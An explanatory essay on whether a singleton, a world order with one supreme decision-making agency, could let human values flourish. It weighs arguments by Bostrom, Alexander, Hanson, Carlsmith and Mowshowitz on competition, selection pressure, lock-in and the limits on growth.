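# Could a Singleton Let Human Values Flourish Without Constraint?

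## What is a singleton, and what would it mean for values to flourish without constraint?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. Writers in philosophy and futures studies use the idea to think about how humanity might govern itself over centuries or millions of years. Some argue that only a singleton could stop competition from eroding what people care about, and that human values could develop freely under its protection. Others reply that any lasting society must keep limits on growth, power and conduct, or that a singleton would decay, split, or make the wrong values permanent.

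The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that the agency at the top would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It would also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency with these powers would count even if it never used them. The United Nations does not count, since it cannot tax the world's population or stop a powerful member from ignoring it.

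How far a singleton's control must extend depends on who else is around. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. The universe could still contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### The forms a singleton could take

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also gives the examples of a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human mind), if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

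Other forms of singleton have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. He also describes a self-enforcing moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, for instance in trade. While few people follow the code, an outsider loses little by staying out. As more people follow it, the outsider loses more, and at some point even someone who thinks the code is silly is better off joining. This works only if followers can spot and punish cheats. The code must also require enough of its followers that world society ends up acting together towards goals. A rule about table manners, for example, could spread to every household on Earth without producing a singleton. Under the general test in the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the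 effective altruism movement, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

The concept of a singleton is broad enough to invite an objection. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader remarked that if a shared moral code is enough, then we already live in a singleton, and nobody would object to keeping that feature of the world. But present-day morality does not stop states from arming against each other, so it falls well short of the coordinated behaviour that Bostrom requires. The remark still points to a difficulty, because the forms of singleton that sound harmless, such as a moral code, are not obviously the forms that sound effective, such as a machine with overwhelming force. Anyone who assumes a singleton would be both harmless and effective still has to show that one arrangement could be both.

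Bostrom thinks a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it aims at. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might enforce only certain background conditions, such as basic security, and people might hardly notice it in their daily lives. It might even work to increase the diversity of its population, if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against picturing a vast, rigid, inefficient bureaucracy that keeps expanding its powers, because only some possible singletons would be like that.

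These claims are all about what is possible, so they don't establish that a tolerant singleton is likely. The same definition also covers some dreadful cases. The wiki entry *Singleton* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, includes the possibility that a singleton destroys civilisation when it comes to power.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

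His main evidence is a historical trend toward higher levels of political organization. People lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a single top level. He also expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and artificial intelligence to help a singleton form. A group with a decisive technical lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. A catastrophe could also make a singleton more likely, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he notes that cryptography may make it harder to form the kinds of singleton that rely on strong central control.

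The trend towards larger political units is weaker evidence for a singleton than it looks. It could continue without ever producing a world government, and that last step differs from the earlier ones. City-states often merged under pressure from outside rivals, and a world government would have none. The number of sovereign states has also risen in recent decades, which counts against the hypothesis. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. The argument from a decisive technical lead doesn't depend on the trend, and it probably gives the hypothesis more support.

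Whether a singleton will form is in any case a separate matter from whether anyone should want one.

### Rivalry, selection and lock-in

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, like the present one, which has several independent powers and no authority above them. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses the term for futures in which no single AI or agent takes over. A united Earth with an independent colony on Mars would also be multipolar by Bostrom's definition.

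Multipolar worlds suffer from coordination problems, in which each party's best move leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, suppose two countries must each decide whether to build up an arsenal, and each ranks the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If neither arms, both get 3. If both arm, both get 2, since they have paid for weapons and gained no advantage. If only one arms, it gets 4 and its neighbour gets 1. Each country does better by arming whatever its neighbour does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour doesn't arm and 2 instead of 1 if the neighbour does. So both arm and get 2, although they could both have had 3. Bostrom considers the ability to solve such problems on a global scale, including arms races, to be the one essential property that every singleton shares.

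Selection pressure is the tendency of whatever grows or spreads faster to make up a rising share of the whole. It can operate even where nobody faces a dilemma. Imagine that 99% of a population lives by a value that lets it grow by 2% a year, while the remaining 1% has dropped the value and grows by 3%. After 500 years the faster group makes up about 57% of the total, and after 1,000 years more than 99%, even though neither group has attacked the other and the slower group has kept growing. This calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for a thousand years and that nobody changes sides, which is seldom true of real populations.

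Lock-in is harder to define. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, rejects the natural definition, a state that society cannot leave, because it excludes rulers who could change course at any time but never do. MacAskill regards such rulers as a central case. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which it is notably uncertain before a lock-in event how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The feature may still change after lock-in. For example, if one of two rival countries came to dominate the world, its victory could settle much of the later course of history even though its system of government might eventually change beyond recognition.

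A singleton is therefore different from a lock-in event. A singleton could keep its future open, or even dissolve itself, as a commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* pointed out. MacAskill also describes ways for values to become fixed without a singleton, such as through binding treaties that AI systems enforce. The two often go together because a singleton has no outside rivals to disrupt its plans.

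### Three kinds of constraint

The phrase "without constraint" is ambiguous. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to spend Sundays at the seaside could face three different obstacles.

Three kinds of constraint can limit how a shopkeeper lives. Competitive constraints come from the need to keep up with rivals. If the shop across the road opens on Sundays, a shopkeeper who closes may lose customers to it. An authority sets and enforces imposed constraints, such as a law that fines shops for closing at weekends. Material constraints come from finite resources and physical law, so even with no rival and no law, the shopkeeper can't be behind the counter and on the beach at once.

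If the law instead ordered every shop to close on Sundays, the town would add an imposed constraint but remove a competitive one, because no shop would lose customers to another that stayed open. The shopkeeper might well feel freer, though a neighbour who wanted to trade on Sundays would feel less free, with good reason. The case for a singleton rests on making the same exchange across a whole civilisation, and much of the disagreement is about which imposed constraints are acceptable in return for removing competitive ones.

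"Flourish" also needs explaining. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what people fear losing: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, assumes that good futures need agents who care about such things and have a decent amount of power to act on them, though he grants that this isn't obvious. Including reflection complicates the idea of flourishing, because a singleton that perfectly preserved its founders' moral opinions would keep their values alive but stop them from growing, which is hard to call flourishing.

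### A strong claim and a weak one

Bostrom's definition is enough to show that values could not flourish "without constraint" under a singleton on a strong reading of that phrase, which rules out limits of any kind. A singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, and to stay a singleton it must use that ability whenever someone tries to build a rival power. Building a rival power would therefore be off limits to everyone. Material constraints would remain as well, since energy would still be conserved and two people could not each have the same hilltop to themselves.

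It isn't even clear that people should want the strong version. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* raises the worry that removing essential constraints could damage something we hold dear. It starts with a person who always knows the best way to satisfy every desire and has the willpower to follow it. Only one action would ever look reasonable to this person, so the experience of choosing freely might disappear. The author is not much troubled by this case but takes the general worry seriously.

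The weak reading is the one worth arguing about. On this reading, values would face no competitive constraints and few imposed ones, but material constraints would remain. LessWrong's entry describes a similar arrangement, in which a singleton need not manage everything in its domain and could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits.

Whether constraints are "few" depends on their weight as well as their number. A single rule about how many children anyone may have would weigh more on most lives than a hundred rules about parking. Asking people whether they feel constrained wouldn't settle the matter either. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a future dictatorship might sincerely endorse it, because the regime would have designed them to, and it would then have no need to watch or coerce them. Hardly any rules would be in force, but the regime would have constrained its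 citizens through how it made their minds, and a sensible version of the weak claim has to count that constraint as imposed.

People on opposite sides often have different constraints in mind, as the comments on Yudkowsky's post show. Yudkowsky feared competitive constraint, in which many agents, each with full physical power over matter and able to attack the others, would have to spend vast resources on defence and deterrence. One commenter, who described a fear of government as close to a phobia, feared imposed constraint. The commenter preferred contending powers "and lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton that came to mind, expecting that a tyrant would sooner or later seize the controls and freedom would have little hope of returning. Each could accept everything the other said about the danger without changing their own conclusion. A person can also live under both constraints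 at once, as a conscript does in a war between two dictatorships.

### The claims in dispute

The hope that a singleton could let human values flourish, in the weak sense, rests on five claims.

In Carlsmith's account, competition destroys values much as a very intense job cuts holiday to the minimum that keeps staff working, and he imagines consciousness being treated the same way. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues nearly the reverse in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). He says competition produced kindness and friendship in the first place, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Earth: A Status Report*, accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, "including as needed their values", and is grateful to be alive in such a world. The disagreement is therefore about both whether values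 will change and whether the change would be a loss.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could hold back competition by deliberately changing which traits help people thrive and multiply. Carlsmith is less sure that anyone could, because it would take so much foresight and control and because selection works on many levels at once.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) rejects the premise, arguing that neither minds nor political communities can ever be fully unified.

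A singleton can leave people free, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can last, at least on Bostrom's account, in which it would last by using mind control. Mind control is about as heavy a constraint as an authority could impose, so a defender of a lasting singleton that leaves people free needs another source of stability.

The hope that a singleton would let human values flourish assumes that it can be trusted, both at its founding and ever after. Millidge objects that a singleton has no checks and balances on it. Bostrom thinks a good singleton is possible, but concedes that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

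## Would open competition wear human values away?

The best-known case for a singleton is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that competition, if it runs long enough, destroys everything people care about, and that only a ruler over the whole universe could stop it. By tradition, parents sacrificed their children to the ancient god Moloch in return for victory in war. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for any system that continues even though everyone in it wants it to stop.

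### From a trap to a Gardener

Alexander starts with an imaginary country that has two rules. The first is that every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that if anyone breaks, criticises or fails to enforce a rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Everybody hates the rules, including the leaders, but they all obey because each expects the rest to enforce them.

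He then gives fourteen examples, most of them from real life, such as arms races, sweatshops and cancer. An invented example about rats shows most clearly how a value could disappear. A few rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island can't feed any more. One sect then gives up art and uses the time to look for food, so slightly more of its young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, even if none of them ever disliked it, and any group that takes it up again dies out.

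Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. When competitors fight for something like profit or survival, they may get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest disappear. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, none of them is ahead any more, but the value is gone. The process then repeats with other values until the competitors have nothing left to sacrifice.

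Alexander gives four reasons why life is not like that yet. Humanity has spare resources for the moment, like sea creatures that find a dead whale on the ocean floor and feast until others arrive. Physical limits also help, since a slave owner who stops feeding the slaves soon gets less work out of them. Competitors often win by giving people what they want. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to make coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Finally, people can coordinate by agreeing on rules and enforcing them.

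He expects technology to undo the first three. Minds that could copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources, and drugs could push workers past the limits of their bodies. If a robot picked coffee more cheaply, the plantation would no longer need to attract workers, and people without wages couldn't buy much from it.

That leaves coordination, which Alexander compares to a garden where one gardener decides what grows. A garden the size of one country would not be enough. A country that banned dangerous research and shielded its people from the market could still lose to rivals that did neither, copy them, or spend more and more on keeping them out. Alexander therefore concludes that humanity has to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". His candidate is a superintelligent machine so far ahead of everyone else that it can permanently suppress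 all competition.

Alexander writes that if the machine shared human values, it could let them "flourish unconstrained by natural law". He is answering the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks societies should obey nature's rule that the fitter competitor wins, so "natural law" here refers to competition rather than physics. Material constraints would remain.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that because some values put their holders at a competitive disadvantage, all values will disappear. This follows only where competition is intense enough to eliminate anyone who won't give up a value for an advantage, and Alexander accepts that it often isn't. In his last four examples, which include education and science, competition wastes a great deal but doesn't push anyone down to subsistence. His confidence about the long run rests on imagining technology that improves without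 limit, and he has no examples of that.

### What selection could remove

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published ten years before Alexander's essay, describes in more detail what might be lost. He imagines a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and then connect parts of one mind to parts of another. A copied mind can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and even an executive module to run its personal life. Minds that insist on doing all this themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the minds that rent modules outcompete them.

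This process may leave no minds that feel anything. Bostrom describes a society full of intricate and very intelligent structures that is "in a sense" uninhabited, because nobody is there to benefit from its wealth. In his view, a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human. He also admits that the modules might work well together only if they were closely fitted to one another, in bundles about the size of a human mind. Something like a person would then survive, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

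In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Art, friendship, sport and jokes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not hinder them. But the most successful workers of the future might do only dull, intense work that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom takes this possibility seriously because people today don't try to have as many descendants as they can. A man with that goal would donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Hardly anyone does, because human desires evolved in a world without sperm banks or contraception. If current conditions lasted long enough, selection would probably favour people who want children for their own sake or who can't stand birth control. Culture can raise birth rates sooner. Among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, the average woman has nine children.

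Slow human reproduction also slows selection, but copied minds would not have that limit. If one mind and all its copies each made a new copy every week, there would be about 4,500 trillion of them after a year, given enough computers to run them. No economy could grow that fast. Even settlers spreading out at the speed of light would add territory at a rate proportional only to the square of the time elapsed, while the number of copies would grow exponentially. Without some limit on copying, average income would fall until minds could barely afford to keep running.

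Perhaps play would survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is useful to the peacock because a weak bird could not grow one, and dancing or poetry may work in the same way. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying would not need. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as a bank now checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging wealth by a Rolex. A display can also use up resources without having any value, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own property to outdo each other.

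Bostrom describes two ways that "eudaemonic" agents, his term for those who still care about play and experience, could lose such a competition. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He calls the second result a disaster too, because the resources that went to others could have supported many more good lives. Not everybody will agree with him. If a million people went on writing poetry in safety while joyless machines filled the rest of the galaxy, someone who cares mainly about those people would have little to object to. Much of the alarm about competition therefore depends on caring what happens to the rest of the galaxy.

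Bostrom argues that only a singleton, an order with no rivals, would be free of this selection pressure. A single country could protect play and consciousness within its borders, but it would produce less than countries that did not, and selection would resume among countries. He is much more cautious than Alexander about how likely the danger is. He says there is no strong reason to believe or to doubt that evolution will take one of these courses by default, and that he only wants to shake people's confidence that it won't.

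### A small advantage over a long time

Selection can work through a much smaller gap in growth than the earlier one between 2% and 3% a year. Suppose that one person in a million follows a way of life that grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. After t years the ratio of this group to the rest has risen by a factor of e^(0.001t). The two are equal in size when that factor reaches a million, so

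t = ln(10^6) / 0.001 ≈ 13,800 years.

After 10,000 years the faster group is still only about 2% of the total, but by year 16,000 it is about 90%. Its starting size matters far less than the gap in growth rates. A group that began as one in a billion would need only about 6,900 more years to reach the same share. With a gap of one full percentage point, the two groups would be equal in size in under 1,400 years.

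As in the earlier example, the gap has to last, this time for longer than people have farmed. There also has to be room for the population to grow. If the slower majority started at eight billion and grew by 1% a year over the whole period, it would outnumber the atoms in the Milky Way. Overall growth would have to stop long before then, and the advantage could persist only as an edge in competition for a fixed amount of space.

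The weakest assumption is that nobody leaves the faster-reproducing group. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose members are Christians who try to have as many children as they can. Supporters calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while others had two, they would be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, because for every 100 people at the start, the movement's 2 would become 8, then 32, then 128, while everyone else stayed at 98. But according to the movement's own literature, about four in five very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at the same rate, the movement would shrink by 20% each generation, even with eight children per couple.

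Slower losses of members matter too. In the example with a gap of 0.1 points, suppose that a fraction m of the faster-growing group joins the majority each year and nobody moves the other way. The group's share then levels off at 1 − m/0.001. That is half the population if one member in 2,000 leaves each year, and if one in 1,000 leaves, the group's share never grows.

Selection among human ways of life is unreliable because people change their minds and their children rebel. It might be more reliable among copied minds. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes and repeated checks to make copying almost perfect, in which case a mind that cared only about growth could have descendants who all kept that goal. But such copying would preserve kinder values just as well, so the outcome would depend on whether agents with those values can grow as fast as the others.

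### The race for empty stars

The economist Robin Hanson studied a case where they seemingly can't. To help astronomers who look for alien civilisations, he modelled how colonists would behave after spreading through space for a very long time, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The colonists send out ships called seeds. Each seed that survives lands at an "oasis", such as a star, where its colony builds up resources and then launches its own seeds.

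Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that colonists' values differ or can mutate, and that each colony is free to act on its own. In his model, no authority enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first takes them.

Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches, after it has paid for the launching equipment. Let C be the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The average colony then delivers

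G = R / (C × A)

seeds to the next set of oases. At the very front all the oases are empty, so every seed that arrives can found a colony.

Now suppose G is greater than 1 at the front. The colonists there are multiplying, so some of them could launch earlier, with fewer resources, or fly farther before landing. Their numbers would grow more slowly, but they would pull ahead and become the new front. Their descendants could then do the same, until G has fallen to 1 and there is no surplus left to trade for speed. From then on, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, so a colony that launches a million seeds can expect to lose 999,999 of them.

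This can happen without anyone wanting it. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays, explains that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those who value whatever keeps them there.

Hanson compares the resulting wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists who fall behind the front keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after it, with no interest in building anything that lasts. They also ignore resources that would take too long to benefit them. They therefore leave a great deal that more patient settlers might use later. Hanson says he has hardly explored this possibility, but he notes that a later wave from the same origin would have to travel at about 79% of the first wave's speed to reach half the volume,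 since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson explained why an agreement among colonists to slow down would be hard to enforce. Because the colonization front already moves as fast as anyone can keep up with, the resources needed to catch a cheat who has slipped ahead rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he put more weight on agreement, writing that the mix of colonists would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

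Selection also needs many generations to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations. If ships crossed from galaxy to galaxy in a few long jumps, internal competition might lead to different strategies. In any case, the number of jumps is limited because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

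A more basic way out is for colonists with good values to travel as fast as anyone and start building good lives only when the front has moved on. They would need to carry only a set of instructions, which would add very little weight to the machinery and data that such a ship needs anyway. If the extra weight slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Hanson's model excludes this by assuming that those who fall behind still want what those at the front want. That would be true of colonists whose values mutate, but it need not be true of colonists who copy their instructions without error and have the self-control to wait.

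### Contests that bargaining can end

Carlsmith thinks that Alexander's essay conflates two problems. One is the ordinary coordination problem, which Carlsmith calls a negative-sum dynamic. Alexander's fish farm story is a pure example. A thousand farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1, making $999 while the others make $699. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, their earnings fall to zero.

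All thousand owners would gain from a rule requiring filters, which is why Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such contests. Nobody wants the bad result, and better technology may make it easier for rivals to bind themselves to an agreement.

The other problem is that good values might lose even if nobody wasted anything. Whether they would depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano brought the term into discussions of AI from the mathematics of games. The argument for the assumption relies on symmetry. Suppose a hostile group controls 1% of the world's resources and finds a very good way to gain power. Everyone else can divide into 99 groups of the same size and copy it. Each group should then do as well as the hostile one, so together they should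 keep about 99%. The groups can use the same strategy despite having different goals, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips can behave identically until they start using what they have won.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants growth and power for their own sake. It would burn up a whole galaxy if that let it reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip-maker would sign a treaty against doing this, because a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips. The locust has no reason to sign, because a bargain must offer each side something it prefers to fighting, and the locust prefers to fight.

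Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals have no such scruples.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that copying it defeats the purpose.
- Good agents may have to protect frail human bodies, which gives an enemy something to threaten.
- An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can save the cost of making sure.
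- Some values may be easier to talk people into than others.
- Reckless agents may get ahead by acting before they have thought, even if they would regret it on reflection.

He adds that liberal societies have done well for about a hundred years, which is not much evidence about which political arrangements would win in the long run.

Some of these worries are stronger than others. Scruples are a handicap only against opponents who lack them, and honest agents may make allies more easily. Carlsmith admitted to a questioner that it was a little unfair to talk of the assumption failing, because that lets him pick, from all possible values, the ones that would beat good values. An opponent with those values would also have to come into existence and grow strong. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

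Much also depends on whether space favours defenders. If whoever settles a star first can hold it with few resources, locusts can take only what they reach first, and good agents who move quickly will keep a large share. Nobody has the evidence to settle this. Carlsmith is not confident that defence would be easier, though he often meets people who are. He concludes that the best futures would need limits on at least the power-maximisers.

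### Would a world of power-maximisers be so bad?

He also doubts his own nightmare scenario, and came to regret the word "locust" because it makes the answer sound obvious. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other, so their world would probably contain a great deal of intelligence and learning. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, that world would be full of conscious beings, and Bostrom's uninhabited society would be much less likely. But nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether such minds would be conscious.

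Carlsmith is less hopeful about other values. He finds it harder to make the case for pleasure, though it might go with getting what one wants. He questions the view that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, because missiles also function well and are not that beautiful. Power-maximisers might cooperate because it benefited them, but that would give them no reason to be kind to the weak. He does think that their world might be varied, more like an ecosystem than a universe of identical paperclips, though it would also have wars. He suggests that people might feel about it as they feel about nature today, which some find wonderful and others appalling.

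He still thinks a world of unlimited competition could well be terrible, and that the chance of this is high enough to rule out letting it happen. This judgement about risk is easier to defend than Alexander's claim that everything of value would certainly be lost.

### Why so much has survived

If competition wears human values away, it has done so slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz argues this in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, which responds to Alexander's examples one at a time. Most countries spend a modest part of their income on their armies, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Foragers never died out completely. Nearly all the cells in a human body are not cancerous, and most people die of causes other than cancer.

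Mowshowitz thinks gloomy readers have confused ordinary competition with perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell an identical product, buyers know everything about it, and anyone can enter or leave. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves firms nothing to spare for generosity. Real firms usually have some slack because they have regular customers or a product others can't quite match, and they can spend part of it on things they care about. Mowshowitz also suspects that when people do give up what they value, they mostly do it so that others will notice the sacrifice, and only rarely because it makes them more efficient. He says he has not yet justified this claim.

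Other replies to Alexander look at how people get out of traps. His country of electric shocks would struggle to last once families discussed its rules. Somebody would call the rules mad, the relatives would refuse to kill one of their own, and the news would spread. People who deal with each other repeatedly often learn to cooperate, and most of them care at least a little about others. Rivals can also agree to stop fighting. In March 2000 the payment companies PayPal and X.com, which had been trying to destroy each other, agreed to merge on equal terms. But they escaped competition by putting themselves under one management, which is Alexander's own remedy on a small scale.

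These replies are convincing about the present but much weaker against the long-run argument. Mowshowitz concedes that the defences he describes would not hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, or against any other very powerful optimiser. Alexander never denied that life is good now, but he thinks the reasons are temporary.

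A deeper objection is that competition made human values in the first place. Millidge points out that cooperative groups beat selfish individuals, and everyday experience shows that shops prosper by pleasing their customers. Carlsmith answers the point about shops by arguing that markets serve whoever has the money. If one unconscious machine wanted staples and another wanted paperclips, a market would serve both very well, and factories would be built everywhere without benefiting any conscious being.

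Bostrom gives a more general answer. He uses "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so before, and he thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arose, it died out before intelligent beings evolved. Those on the remaining planets would all look back on a long history of success. We would see the same past whether evolution tends towards minds like ours or we were very lucky, so we can't infer which is true just from our being here. And even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the traits that helped tribes of foragers succeed may not help minds that can copy themselves in an afternoon.

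That answer seems right, and it removes a reason for optimism, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect competition to wear human values away. Kindness arose under competition, so the two are compatible in at least some conditions, though nobody knows how unusual those conditions are.

Values might change beyond recognition, and that might be fine. Alexander describes a future in which copied minds edit away their own capacity for art and love. He calls it Hanson's nightmare, but admits that Hanson, who is grateful to live in a world where values evolve, does not call it one. But any survivors of such a process would probably be glad of it, including Bostrom's drudges, if selection had made them enjoy their repetitive work.

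## What would a singleton have to limit in order to protect human values?

If competition can drive out things that people value, a singleton might protect those things by changing what competition rewards. With no rivals, it could tax some ways of life, subsidise others and ban a few. Each measure would impose a constraint, so the case for a singleton depends on how many constraints it would need and how much they would restrict people.

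### Changing what pays

Bostrom lists four dangers that a singleton could avert: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards a terrible future.

An arms race is the simplest case. In the earlier example, two countries get 2 points each if both arm and 3 each if neither does. Suppose an authority fines a country 2 points for arming. A country that arms alone now gets 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by staying disarmed. If its neighbour arms, it gets 0 by arming too and 1 by staying disarmed. So neither country arms, and the authority never collects a fine. The countries have lost a freedom, but neither wanted the weapons for their own sake. Even if they would never have fought, they save the money they would have spent on arming.

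The race for the stars has a similar remedy. Hanson's colonists waste resources because whoever reaches a star first keeps it. An authority could assign every star an owner before any ships set out. Arriving early would then bring no reward, and settlers could travel at whatever speed used the fewest resources. The rule would have to be in force before the first launch, because a cheat with a head start would be hard to catch.

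Bostrom uses "extreme inequality" to mean that one state or small group might gain a decisive technical lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize most of the world's resources. He thinks a singleton founded beforehand could share things out more fairly. If ten countries each have a one in ten chance of winning everything, and a country's first trillion dollars matters far more to it than its tenth trillion, all ten should prefer a guaranteed tenth of the total. Carlsmith argues similarly, in an essay on Alexander's Gardener, that agents in general gain much less from a struggle for power if they are quickly satisfied. But the ten countries would have to sign an agreement early, since a country that is clearly winning has little reason to share.

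To stop evolution from taking a bad course, an authority would have to keep adjusting the rewards for as long as the pressure lasted. Suppose one group has given up leisure, so its wealth would grow by 3% a year while another group's would grow by 2%. An annual tax of just under 1% of the faster group's wealth would reduce its growth to 2% and hold both groups' shares steady. The tax could be smaller if the authority gave the money to the slower group. If the two groups were equally wealthy, taking half a percentage point of growth from one and adding it to the other would leave both growing at 2.5%.

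Under this arrangement, people who take Sundays off still produce less than people who don't, which leaves the whole society poorer than it might have been. The levy only prevents that lower output from driving out everyone who chooses leisure.

### Who could escape the levy?

Suppose that one part in a billion of all wealth escapes the levy. It grows at 3% a year while everything else grows at 2%, so it equals the rest after

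t = ln(10^9) / 0.01 ≈ 2,070 years.

A singleton that wants to protect values for millions of years can't ignore the possibility that tax evasion will go unnoticed for two thousand years. If escape is permanent, enforcement must be nearly complete.

The sum looks less alarming if inspectors keep searching. Suppose they find 2% of the hidden wealth each year and bring it back under the levy. Hidden wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest but loses two points to the inspectors, so its share shrinks. Even if a millionth of the taxed wealth goes into hiding every year, the hidden share levels off at about one part in ten thousand. The authority can therefore tolerate a fair amount of evasion, provided that it can search everywhere and finds hidden wealth faster than that wealth outgrows the rest.

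A singleton would also have to pay its inspectors. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of singleton would lose a good deal to extra layers of bureaucracy, and he doesn't assume that the gains from coordination would always outweigh those losses.

The speed of enforcement matters as much as its reach. If minds in computers doubled their numbers every week, a single illegal copier could match a law-abiding population of a billion in 30 weeks. Inspectors would have to find half of the illegal copies every week just to stop their number from rising. Annual audits, like those of a tax office, would be far too slow.

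### Growth runs out of room

The limits discussed so far apply to people who threaten to outgrow others. A world where everyone grew at the same rate and nobody wished anyone harm would still need a limit, because steady growth would eventually need more space than is available.

A population growing 1% a year multiplies by about 10^43 in 10,000 years. Between year 10,000 and year 20,000 it would multiply by 10^43 again, but the volume that settlers could reach below the speed of light would grow only eightfold, because it increases with the cube of time.

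Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when this limit would take effect. They picture a civilisation that needs more energy every year and gets it by settling new stars in an expanding sphere. When the radius of a sphere grows by 1%, its volume grows by about 3%. For the volume to grow at a rate r, a sphere of radius X must therefore push its edge outwards at a speed of rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

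X = 3c / r,

which is 300 light years for growth of 1% a year. Starting from the energy that humanity uses now, the civilisation would get there in about 4,400 years. At 3% a year it would take about 1,340 years.

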